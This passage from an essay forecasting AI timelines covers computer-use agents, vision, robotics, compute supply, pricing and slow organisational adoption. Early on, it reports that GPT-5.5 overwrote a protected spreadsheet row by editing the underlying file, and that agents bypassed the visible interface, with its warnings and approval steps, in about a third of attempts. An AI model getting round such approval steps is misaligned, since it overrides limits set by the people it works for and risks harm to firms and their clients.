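Working through code, files and APIs is also usually cheaper than working through the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work that way, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between the two. GPT-5.5 wrote a quarter as much output per task and earned the same partial credit, but Opus finished more tasks, 18.2% against 13.0%. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that Opus finished more because it used the screen more.

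The individual cases suggest it was part of the reason. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a message approving one of the purchases. In a presentation task, GPT-5.5 replaced an animated transition with a series of pictures, which might look similar but wouldn't let a colleague edit the transition. XLANG Lab found that the two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their attempts. This could be risky in an accounting firm, because the warnings and approval steps are often in the interface.

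Many old or specialised programs also lack an API, since somebody has to build one for each program. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes GPT-6 Astra as a way around this, since it can move between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. Better vision can therefore shorten the diffusion gap even for work that an agent could in principle do through code.

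The best systems will probably use both methods. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, lets agents choose between the screen and typed commands. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks. Astra scored 59.3%. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Astra's successor scored 5.2 points more at less than a third of the cost.

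Direct access doesn't help when the information exists only as an image, such as a paper receipt, a photograph of a building site or a plan with handwritten corrections. It also fails when an outside organisation controls the software. For example, if a government portal accepts claims only through a web form, an accountant has to use the form unless the portal's owner adds an API.

Working through code also doesn't help much when the product has to look right. Code can detect overlapping text boxes, but not easily a poster that looks shoddy. Zieminski found that Fable 5.2 draws by writing coordinates without seeing the result, and that showing it one screenshot fixed most of the problems. In one of XLANG Lab's engineering tasks, agents read the dimensions on a drawing and built a support bracket in the CAD program FreeCAD. The bracket looked plausible, but its geometry was wrong because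 the agents had lost track of which dimension belonged to which feature, even though code gave them precise control over the shape.

Checking visual work is hard for the same reason. The Center for AI Safety says its AI judge is lenient partly because it can't operate design software well enough to inspect a 3D model. If a firm had AI agents check each other's drawings, both the agent making a drawing and the agent checking it would have this problem.

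### Which dates perception still moves

Perception no longer looks like a serious obstacle to AI doing accounting, law or administration. Most of the information in these jobs is text or numbers, models can find the right button on a screen, and they fail at long computer tasks mainly because they lose track of the work. Models will still misread some documents, which affects how much checking a firm needs, but this probably delays the capability date by a few months at most.

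Design, architecture and much of engineering are different, because the drawing or model is the product. By October 2025, top models could beat most people at visual puzzles given as text, while the SPACE trend reaches the average person's score at the end of 2026. By this rough comparison, sight is a little over a year behind reasoning. An architect has a better trained eye than the average person and is responsible for exact dimensions, so a delay of one to two years is a reasonable guess for these occupations. Animation and film editing could take longer.

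The delay could also be shorter. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in November, up from 17.9% for the version released two months earlier. Much of the index is visual work, so such a large rise would be hard to explain if models were improving only at writing and code.

How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. If AI has to do most knowledge work better than most people, slow progress in architecture and animation need not delay AGI. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition, a two-year delay in animation alone could delay AGI by two years.

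## Work that needs a body

An AI system that works only through a computer can't do physical work, such as walking around a building site to inspect it. The share of the economy this excludes depends on whether one counts jobs, wages or tasks. Dingel and Neiman made the best-known estimate in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). They found that people could plausibly do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI that could do only those jobs couldn't do the other 63%, which paid 54% of wages.

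### From jobs to tasks

Dingel and Neiman used O*NET surveys in which workers describe what they do. They classified an occupation as impossible to do from home if it met any of 15 conditions, such as that workers were outdoors every day, spent most of their time on foot, or rated inspecting equipment and structures as very important to the job. They counted every other occupation as possible from home, even if it would be difficult to do there, so they call their estimate of 37% an upper bound.

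Some of the method's classifications are odd. It counts 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and excluding them would lower the total to about 31% of jobs. It also counts childcare workers but not tax preparers, perhaps because dealing with the public is an important part of preparing taxes. When Dingel and Neiman judged each occupation by hand instead, they found that 32% of jobs, accounting for 42% of wages, could be done from home.

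Other estimates vary with the test they use. The Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021) put the share of employment that needs no physical presence at 42% in February 2020, up from 35% in 2003. A McKinsey analysis from the World Economic Forum (2020) found that in advanced economies, just over 20% of workers could spend at least three days of the working week away from the office without becoming less effective.

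All of these figures describe where a person can work, which is a poor guide to what AI can do. They may overstate what AI can do, because a teacher on a video call is still an adult whom the pupils know. They may also understate it, because a single physical requirement excludes a whole occupation. Nursing is excluded, for example, but an AI could still take over much of nurses' record-keeping.

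Counting tasks avoids the second problem. Epoch AI had GPT-4o label every task in the O*NET database and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. That is close to 37% only by coincidence, since the 37% counts whole jobs rather than tasks. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations, and all of the top three in only 18%. An AI that did every remote task would change many jobs but take over few of them completely. These numbers are rough, because GPT-4o's labels got only a small manual check and a share of tasks isn't a share of hours.

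### The physical part of a desk job

The amount of physical work in knowledge jobs varies widely between professions. Dingel and Neiman estimated the share of jobs that can be done from home in two ways, using their main method and their own judgement. The main method gives only 5% for healthcare practitioners and technicians, many of whom have to touch their patients. For the sciences, where somebody has to run the experiments, it gives 54%, but their judgement gives only 36%. For architects and engineers, the main method gives the lower figure, 61% against 88%, probably because it excludes anyone for whom inspecting structures is very important, even if they do it once a month. For legal occupations, the figures are 97% and 84%. Lawyers appear in court mostly because of the court's rules, since they could speak to a judge by video.

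These differences also affect how soon a machine could take over the physical part. A site inspection is mostly moving around and looking. A $29,000 drone can already scan boilers and mine shafts autonomously, as Rivière and Denain report in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026). A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen has to judge resistance and pain by touch, which is much harder to automate. Laboratory work falls in between. Ordinary programmed machines can move vials between fixed positions all day, but a new experiment often needs a new arrangement of equipment.

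Suppose a civil engineer works 40 hours a week, eight of them on building sites, and AI takes over the other 32. This saves at most 80% of the labour. A firm with ten such engineers still needs 80 hours of site work a week, equivalent to two full-time jobs. The real saving is likely to be smaller, because an engineer who didn't design a drainage system has to read the AI's design before a site visit to know where the system might fail. If that reading adds two hours a week per engineer, the saving falls to 75%.

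The number of jobs lost also depends on demand. Each engineer can support five times as many projects, so the firm keeps all ten if customers want five times as many, but only four if they want twice as many. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses the same question for lawyers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the last 10% of a job could expand to fill the day, but demand for legal work might not grow enough for that. The essay also warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the automated items, which is a fair criticism of the 80% figure.

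If hours were divided in the same proportions as the task weights, AI could do at most 60% of the labour in an occupation that only just met GDPval's threshold for digital work, a lower ceiling than the engineer's.

### Why robots are behind

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that animals evolved these two abilities over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing how complicated they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are bad at it.

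The observation has held up well for handling objects. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, but in February 2026 the closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was positioning one type of plank while a person drove the screws. The observation has held up less well for vision, since models now read screens and charts accurately, and it fails for much of navigation, since robots already deliver meals, haul ore and inspect the seabed. Rivière and Denain point out that a 10 cm error is harmless when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Simulators can also teach navigation fairly well because they don't have to reproduce the forces between a finger and an object.

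A shortage of data is a large part of the problem. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. No comparable record exists of how hard people grip things or how they correct a slip, so robotics companies have to collect much of it themselves, often by having people guide robots through a task. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review also treats data as a challenge peculiar to robotics. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained one of its models on data from about 104 homes, which took a lot of work to arrange but is still a small sample of the world's homes. It helps to start from a model that has already learned from text, pictures or other robots' experience. The Toyota Research Institute tested such a model in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and on nearly every task it did at least as well as robots trained on a single task.

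The need for touch makes physical work harder still. A person turning a key feels it catch and adjusts, but Physical Intelligence's robot turned one without any force sensors. Flexible objects such as cables and clothes also change shape as the robot handles them. A client can wait a minute for a language model to answer a tax question, but a robot has only a fraction of a second to tighten its grip on a slipping glass, so it can't run a large, slow model before every movement.

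Safety limits where robots can learn by trial and error. An accountant can correct an AI's draft tax return before filing it, but a robot that drops a pan of hot oil can burn someone before anyone can step in. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks goods from shelves, avoids the problem by working in an area with no people.

### What robots could do in 2026

The table gives some of the best results that Rivière and Denain found in February 2026. Several come from the companies' own demonstrations.

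| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Commercial use |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% | Commercial use, for towels and napkins |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | About 95% | About a quarter | Demonstration |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | About a fifth | Demonstration |
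| Folding jeans | 75% | A tenth or less | Demonstration |
| Physical Intelligence's "Olympic" tasks, such as using a key | About 52% on average | About a fifth, for the key | Demonstration |

Most of these robots practised the same task with similar objects. The robot with the key, for example, never tried a different lock. Laundry and tidying are the main exceptions. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another tidied unfamiliar bedrooms, though it often failed on the first attempt. Even these robots were doing a familiar kind of task in a new place. There is very little evidence on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for replacing a person. Rivière and Denain consider the lack of transfer to new objects and settings the main bottleneck, and advise readers not to assume a robot can make that transfer unless a demonstration shows it.

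Speed matters less than the table suggests, because robots can work longer hours than people. A robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours, or a little over 60% of an eight-hour shift.

Robots are common in industry, but most follow scripts. Amazon has more than a million, mostly with limited autonomy. Humanoid robots, which could in principle use the same tools and doorways as people, are still rare. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) gives an estimate of 13,318 shipped worldwide in 2025. It also reports that the Figure 02 robot worked 1,250 hours at BMW over about ten months, roughly 70% of a full-time employee's hours. It puts the productivity of UBTech's Walker S2 at 30% to 50% of a person's on selected tasks.

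Production of humanoid robots grew tenfold in 2025, while their real-world use grew by just 10%, according to Interact Analysis (2026). Forecasts for 2026 also differ widely. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects companies to ship 50,000 humanoids in China this year, up from its January forecast of 14,000. I-Connect007 reports that Berg Insight's worldwide estimate is 16,000. The two firms probably count different machines, so neither figure is a good measure of how much work robots are doing.

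### How soon robots could catch up

Industry experts quoted in the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) think the hardest technical breakthroughs have already happened, although they say home robots need further advances. The head of the chip designer Arm predicted that AI-driven robots would automate "large sections" of factory work within five to ten years, according to Fortune (2026). That is plausible because factories can arrange the work around the robot, but we can infer less from it about building sites and patients' homes.

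In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, 112 forecasters give a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000. The price condition is easier to meet, since Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500, so the forecast depends mainly on learning from video. A robot could meet both conditions and still be too clumsy or unreliable to replace a worker. Professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* are divided. One expects an impact on manual jobs in the near term, while another considers humanoids experimental because of their cost, speed, energy use and poor dexterity.

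Production would also limit how fast even a very capable robot could spread. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines this problem. JPMorgan expects US production of humanoids to reach 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Berg Insight expects worldwide shipments to reach 26 million a year by 2040.

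Steady growth to Berg Insight's figure would put about 65 million humanoids in the world by the end of 2040, if none wore out. Working at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day, they would do the work of about 40 million people. If two billion people do physical work, that is 2% of it, or about 8% at full human speed. Other kinds of robot would add to this, and very capable AI might design better factories, but robots would probably not be doing most of the world's physical work until well after 2040. A robot that could do the work might exist much earlier, but the evidence on transfer is too thin to say when.

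### Whether the missing body matters

Under a definition limited to non-physical work, robotics should have no effect on the capability date. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about robots in a separate survey wave, and a system could meet its definition of AGI without being able to pick up a cup. But the effect of robotics depends on how one classifies tasks such as a site inspection, which produces a report but requires observing the site. If such tasks count as physical, the definition excludes them and AI can meet it sooner. If they count as information work, a system needs a camera on the site to do them.

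AI without a body has not stalled on desk work, which is evidence against the more ambitious argument that real understanding of the world requires a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that human understanding grows out of bodily skills and can't be reduced to rules about symbols. If this were true of all intelligence, GPT-6 Astra's success at computer-aided design would be particularly hard to explain, because the work involves three-dimensional objects.

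The weaker claim that some physical common sense is hard to learn without acting is more plausible. Models' poor results on physically impossible videos and the misshapen support bracket, both described in the previous section, fit this view. An experienced engineer would also notice that nobody could get a spanner onto a particular bolt. But models have improved at spatial tasks without bodies, and the Toyota result suggests that training on broad data teaches a robot something useful before it practises a specific task. Experience in a body would probably help with some engineering and design, but there is no good evidence that accounting or law needs it.

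The most practical solution is for people to do the physical work under an AI's direction. A technician with a phone camera could visit the building site while an AI decides what to photograph and writes the report. This could happen long before good robots are available, and it would let AI supply most of the expertise in jobs it can't do alone. It works best where the physical part is simple to describe. The doctor's examination is a poor fit because much of the skill is in the sense of touch, and an AI can't tell a novice what an abnormal abdomen feels like.

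Epoch AI's economic model shows how much those hands would be worth. The model's most important assumption is how easily remote work can replace in-person work. In its pessimistic case, where the two replace each other poorly, a simplified version is

output = 1 / (0.34/*R* + 0.66/*N*)

where *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of in-person work, and today's level of each is 1. If AI makes remote work almost unlimited, the first term disappears and output rises to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times today's level. The shortage of in-person work prevents it from going higher. If half of the displaced remote workers then take up in-person work, as Epoch AI assumes, *N* rises by about 26% and output reaches 1.9 times today's level. More than two-fifths of the gain comes from people who have moved to work that needs a body.

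In Epoch AI's optimistic case, the economy grows more than tenfold because remote work can replace most in-person work. The main evidence is that US output fell by only 9.2% in early 2020, although about a third of workers had moved to working from home. This is weak support for such a large claim, because builders, nurses and drivers mostly kept going to work, and the people who went home had usually been doing computer work already. Their move showed that computer work can be done at home, but not that more of it can make up for a shortage of in-person workers such as nurses.

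## Whether there is enough computing power, and at what price

AI that does desk work needs chips for both training, which produces a better model, and inference, which runs the finished model. Too little compute for training delays the capability date. Too little compute for inference widens the diffusion gap, because an accounting firm can't hand its tax returns to an AI system that has no spare capacity or costs more than an accountant. Training and inference also compete for chips, since a chip that is preparing a tax return can't train the next model at the same time.

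### What training needs

80,000 Hours estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year. This is because each year spending grew about 2.5-fold, chips became about 1.3 times as fast, and adapting them better to AI added roughly another factor of 1.3. Better algorithms also made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains are equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in compute.

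Rising spending has contributed the most to the growth in computing power, but it will be hard to keep multiplying. Krohn's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* reports that the five biggest cloud companies are on track to spend $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chips keep improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, spending has to rise 1.9-fold a year to sustain that growth. Annual spending would then reach nearly $14 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the world economy.

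In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects AI capital spending to total more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If $10 trillion covered 2026 to 2030, then each year spending could grow by only about 35% and the computing power of new chips by only about 1.8-fold. Even this large forecast is therefore compatible with a slowdown in growth.

The build-out has already slowed a little. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If sales keep growing only 2.5-fold a year, capacity growth will eventually slow to that rate.

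The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. After that, as Epoch AI points out, their growth will depend much more on how fast the world makes chips. Reinforcement learning has had a similar one-off boost. Its share of training compute has risen from a tiny fraction in 2024 to more than half now, so the compute used for it can no longer grow much faster than total training compute.

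Training also needs data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the public model designs and datasets of 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. If companies run out of useful text, they could lose the larger of these two sources of progress.

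Models can produce some of the missing data themselves. For example, a company can train its next model on the current model's correct solutions to mathematics problems. Like reinforcement learning, this works best when a program can check the answers. A shortage of data would therefore probably delay progress on accounting work such as judging a suspicious invoice more than it would delay progress in mathematics.

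### Limits expected between 2028 and 2030

80,000 Hours expects compute to keep growing rapidly until at least 2028, then run into limits on chip production and electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. They already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, so production can double once more by displacing phone chips, but after that TSMC has to build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and ASML is the only company that makes the advanced ones. From 2029, even at full capacity, ASML might be able to support only a 20% increase in chip production each year. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would then grow by about 50% a year, instead of roughly tripling each year.

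How much slower growth in compute would delay AI depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three per year, effective compute grows 81-fold in two years. With compute growing by only 50% a year, the same increase would take almost three years if algorithms kept their pace, and more than five if their contribution also fell to 50% a year.

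The limit therefore does not affect a capability date before 2029, but it could delay later ones substantially. If AGI would have arrived at the end of 2032 on current trends, but growth in compute slows at the start of 2029, the last four years of progress would take about six to eleven years, and AGI would arrive between late 2034 and late 2039. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, also expects a world compute bottleneck in about 2028 and lists it among the reasons AGI could come later than expected.

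Electricity could become scarce at around the same time. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales stay at current levels. A further tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to 40% or more, which would require many new power plants.

Even if there is enough electricity overall, it has to reach the data centre. A utility must check whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and often has to build new ones, which can take longer than building the data centre. Some developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. Residents may also oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or the prospect of higher electricity bills, and local officials can refuse permission. American grids and planning boards matter most because 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to *The Epoch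 Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Local opposition would cause only a short delay while compute is growing quickly. If it blocked a quarter of all planned capacity, and developers found no other sites, total compute that was tripling every year would fall about three months behind schedule. If growth fell to 50% a year, the same loss would cause a delay of eight or nine months. A long wait for grid connections is more serious because it can hold up every site at once, although developers can reduce the delay by applying years ahead.

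High AI revenue could loosen most of these limits. 80,000 Hours says electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested $150 billion over the last five years, which is little compared with what AI companies now spend. But chip factories and power lines take time to build, however much money is available, and a war over Taiwan could destroy most of the existing factories. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%.

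### The sudden improvement in pretraining

Data published by OpenAI in November seem to point the other way, because they show the first stage of training improving much faster than before. In this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, or token. It gives a probability to every possible token, and the loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

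Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better models have lower loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of a quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training a better predictor, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. This is plausible because good prediction often requires understanding. For example, it is easier to predict the next line of a computer program if you know what the program is supposed to do.

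OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the probability the models gave to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year on average and now rises by about 17%.

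More chips alone can't explain the faster decline in loss. According to the scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with compute, multiplying compute by a fixed factor reduces loss by roughly a fixed amount. If the slower decline came from tripling compute every year, the faster one would require compute to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. OpenAI must therefore have either found much better methods or not used its growing compute for pretraining in the earlier period.

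The second explanation has some support. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The "seven times faster" figure therefore partly reflects how slow progress had been. Over the whole period from 2022, loss fell by an average of a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the recent one.

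The measurement may also exaggerate the change. The test set was small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the loss. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, and the recent models' results in mathematics and coding also suggest that much of the improvement is real.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and raised the same limitation, but still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after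 pretraining. A fall in loss therefore can't be converted directly into months of progress towards doing an accountant's job.

The recent figures are good evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. They are much weaker evidence that it will keep improving seven times faster than before, since a company can apply its backlog of research only once. Another year of data should show whether the fast rate came from working through that backlog.

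### Whether better algorithms can replace missing chips

The case for substituting better algorithms for more chips rests on how quickly algorithms have improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a developer whose supply of chips stopped growing could still match the effect of a threefold or fourfold yearly increase in compute. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If AI systems take over more of that research, the gains could come faster.

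But researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, because they have to train models to find out which ideas work. 80,000 Hours therefore expects slower growth in compute to slow algorithmic progress too. Each improvement also tends to make the next one harder to find. Maintaining the pace has required a rapidly growing number of researchers, and that growth will probably slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace them.

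Many algorithmic advances also let developers use more compute rather than saving much of it. Patel and Han give the example of changes that keep very large training runs stable. These changes are valuable to a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they don't make up for a lack of chips.

Patel and Han's results fit this view. Together, improvements in data and model design cut the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, halving it every 13 months. That is much slower than the three broader estimates, perhaps because some improvements help only at a scale far beyond their small models. They also tested only public methods, so they may have missed much of what the leading companies know.

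Better algorithms can probably make up for some missing compute for a few years, while researchers still have many untested ideas. They are less likely to do so indefinitely. Alexander is also unsure how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, and says that the argument for a weak dependence has several steps that are hard to follow. In the example above, the whole difference between reaching AGI in 2034 and in 2039 comes from this uncertainty.

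### How many AI workers the chips can support

Once a capable model exists, the number of copies that can work at the same time is

workers = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per worker

As a made-up example, 10 million chips that each produce 500 tokens a second could support 100 million agents using 50 tokens a second each.

A chip's output depends only partly on how fast it calculates. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch large amounts of the model from memory, and for big models, chips also have to pass data to each other. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* therefore includes memory and communication in a measure of inference capacity.

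Li and Bye (2026) made an estimate of this kind for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, to work out how many chips companies could produce from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once, which combines the two token rates in the formula. With the best current models, agents running day and night would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That equals 33 million to 167 million agents running at once, because a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could supply as many working hours as 8 billion employees.

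These figures include chips that nobody has made yet. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with sales, about 36% of the three-year total will exist by the end of 2026. Companies also need compute for training, research and other services. The table applies Li and Bye's conservative assumption that only 20% of compute is used for paid customer work, and then a further assumption that firms use agents only during office hours.

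| Assumptions, each added to those above | Full-time equivalents, best models | Full-time equivalents, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All chips made from 2025 to 2027, running nonstop | 140–700 million | 8 billion |
| Only chips made by the end of 2026 | 50–250 million | 2.9 billion |
| 20% of compute does paid work | 10–50 million | 570 million |
| Agents work 40 hours a week | 2.4–12 million | 140 million |

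Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, higher than the first section's rough figure of 80 million. On the strictest assumptions, there aren't enough chips today for the best models to replace most of those workers' hours, even if the models could do the work. But Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would grow from the last row of the table to 100 million in about 17 to 29 months. Covering the rest of the world, which has several times as many knowledge workers, would take about another year if growth hadn't slowed by then.

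The choice of model matters more than any other assumption. If DeepSeek V4 Pro were good enough for most of an accountant's work, the shortage would nearly disappear, because the same chips could run 11 to 57 times as many agents. A firm could use the cheap model to match payments to invoices and the expensive one for unusual cases.

Working hours are also a poor measure of work done. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, which would raise the effective number of workers, but repeated attempts and checking by other agents would lower it. In an extreme case, OpenAI's solution to a Millennium problem took more than 100 billion tokens. That is nearly 2,800 years of full-time thinking, if human thought equates to about 300 tokens a minute, as 80,000 Hours estimates. A tax return would take far fewer tokens, but one difficult task can use the capacity of a large workforce.

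### How quickly the price falls

Li and Bye estimate that the paid 20% of the 2025–27 chips would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, or about $20,000 to $190,000 a year per full-time equivalent. The best agents are therefore not obviously cheaper than people by the hour, and their advantage comes mainly from working faster.

Prices for any fixed level of ability are falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

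If a system costs *k* times too much and its price falls by a factor of *f* each year, the wait until it is affordable is

wait = ln *k* / ln *f*

If the price falls 13-fold each year, a system that costs 50 times as much as human labour would reach parity in about 1.5 years (ln 50 / ln 13). A system at LEAP's ceiling of five times the cost of human labour would reach it in less than eight months.

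Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new ability falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge extra until competitors catch up. A constant rate of 75-fold a year would shorten the wait to 11 months, and 4.7-fold would lengthen it to two and a half years. If the rate slowed steadily from the first to the second over two years, the wait for a newly achieved ability would be about 13 months.

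The price of the newest work may not follow this curve, since developers often reach a new ability by having agents use more tokens. If a task is ten times as long and takes ten times as many tokens, AI is no more expensive relative to a person, who would also charge about ten times as much. At a given token price, AI becomes relatively more expensive only when token use grows faster than the human time it replaces, for example because more agents work on each problem or make more attempts. If tokens per hour of human work tripled every year, a price that fell 13-fold a year for a fixed ability would fall only about 4.3-fold a year for the newest work, and closing a 50-fold gap would take 2.7 years.

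A benchmark score also leaves out the cost of making an answer safe to use. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye argues that production work includes retries, checking software and a person who approves the result, and that the total cost probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. In the tax example in the section on reliability, the agent cost $5 per return and the accountant's check cost $50, so making the agent free would reduce the bill by less than a tenth.

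According to another comment, investors have been covering AI companies' losses. This subsidy, which could end, may explain some of the fall in prices, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 700-fold fall.

### Rationing in 2026

AI companies ran short of capacity in 2026 even though prices were falling. Sevilla estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The investment firm Apollo described simultaneous shortages of chips, memory, manufacturing capacity and power in *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026). Apollo sells investments, so its account alone would be weak evidence, but customers saw the effects directly.

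According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant was growing rapidly. The Super Data Science Podcast reports that GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its Copilot assistant, and that developers who hadn't reserved capacity in advance often couldn't rent popular chips.

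Such limits can raise the effective price without changing the bill. If an hour of work at peak time uses twice as much of a fixed monthly allowance, its effective price has doubled. The limits also favour large customers who can reserve chips in advance, so a small accounting firm might have to wait longer than a big one.

*Ways to think about token pricing* argues that the shortage is temporary because companies are building a trillion dollars or more of new data centres, models are becoming more efficient, and most of the sudden demand came from software development alone. Li and Bye also think supply could exceed demand and leave a glut of agents. But if the sudden adoption of AI in software development was enough to exhaust supply, accounting and law could have the same effect when agents become good enough for them. Shortages might then recur for several years as each new use adds to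 the demand for chips.

A shortage of computing power is unlikely to stop firms from using AI where it saves a lot of labour. In the tax example, the agent costs $5 per return, and the firm would still gain from using it at any price below $100, even after paying for an accountant's check and the remaining mistakes. A twentyfold price rise would affect work much more where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person, or where one task needs thousands of agents.

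## Why organisations adopt slowly

Suppose an accounting firm could easily afford an AI agent that prepared tax returns better than its accountants did. The firm would still have to give the agent access to its files, explain how it wants returns prepared and find other work for its accountants. Such changes took decades with earlier technologies. AI is spreading faster, but in early 2026 it was saving only about 2% of American working hours.

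### From a capable system to changed work

The first obstacle is usually getting the agent access to client records, tax software and messaging, which in most firms are separate systems with separate permissions. The people who control the permissions have good reason to hesitate, because an agent that can read every client's file could also leak them all. They would take the blame for a leak but get little credit for a faster tax return, so they can take months to answer a request.

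The agent also has to know how the firm actually works, which the manual rarely describes accurately. Experienced staff carry much of this knowledge in their heads. The firm has to persuade them to write it down, but they tend to be its busiest people, and they may suspect that the agent will replace them once they do.

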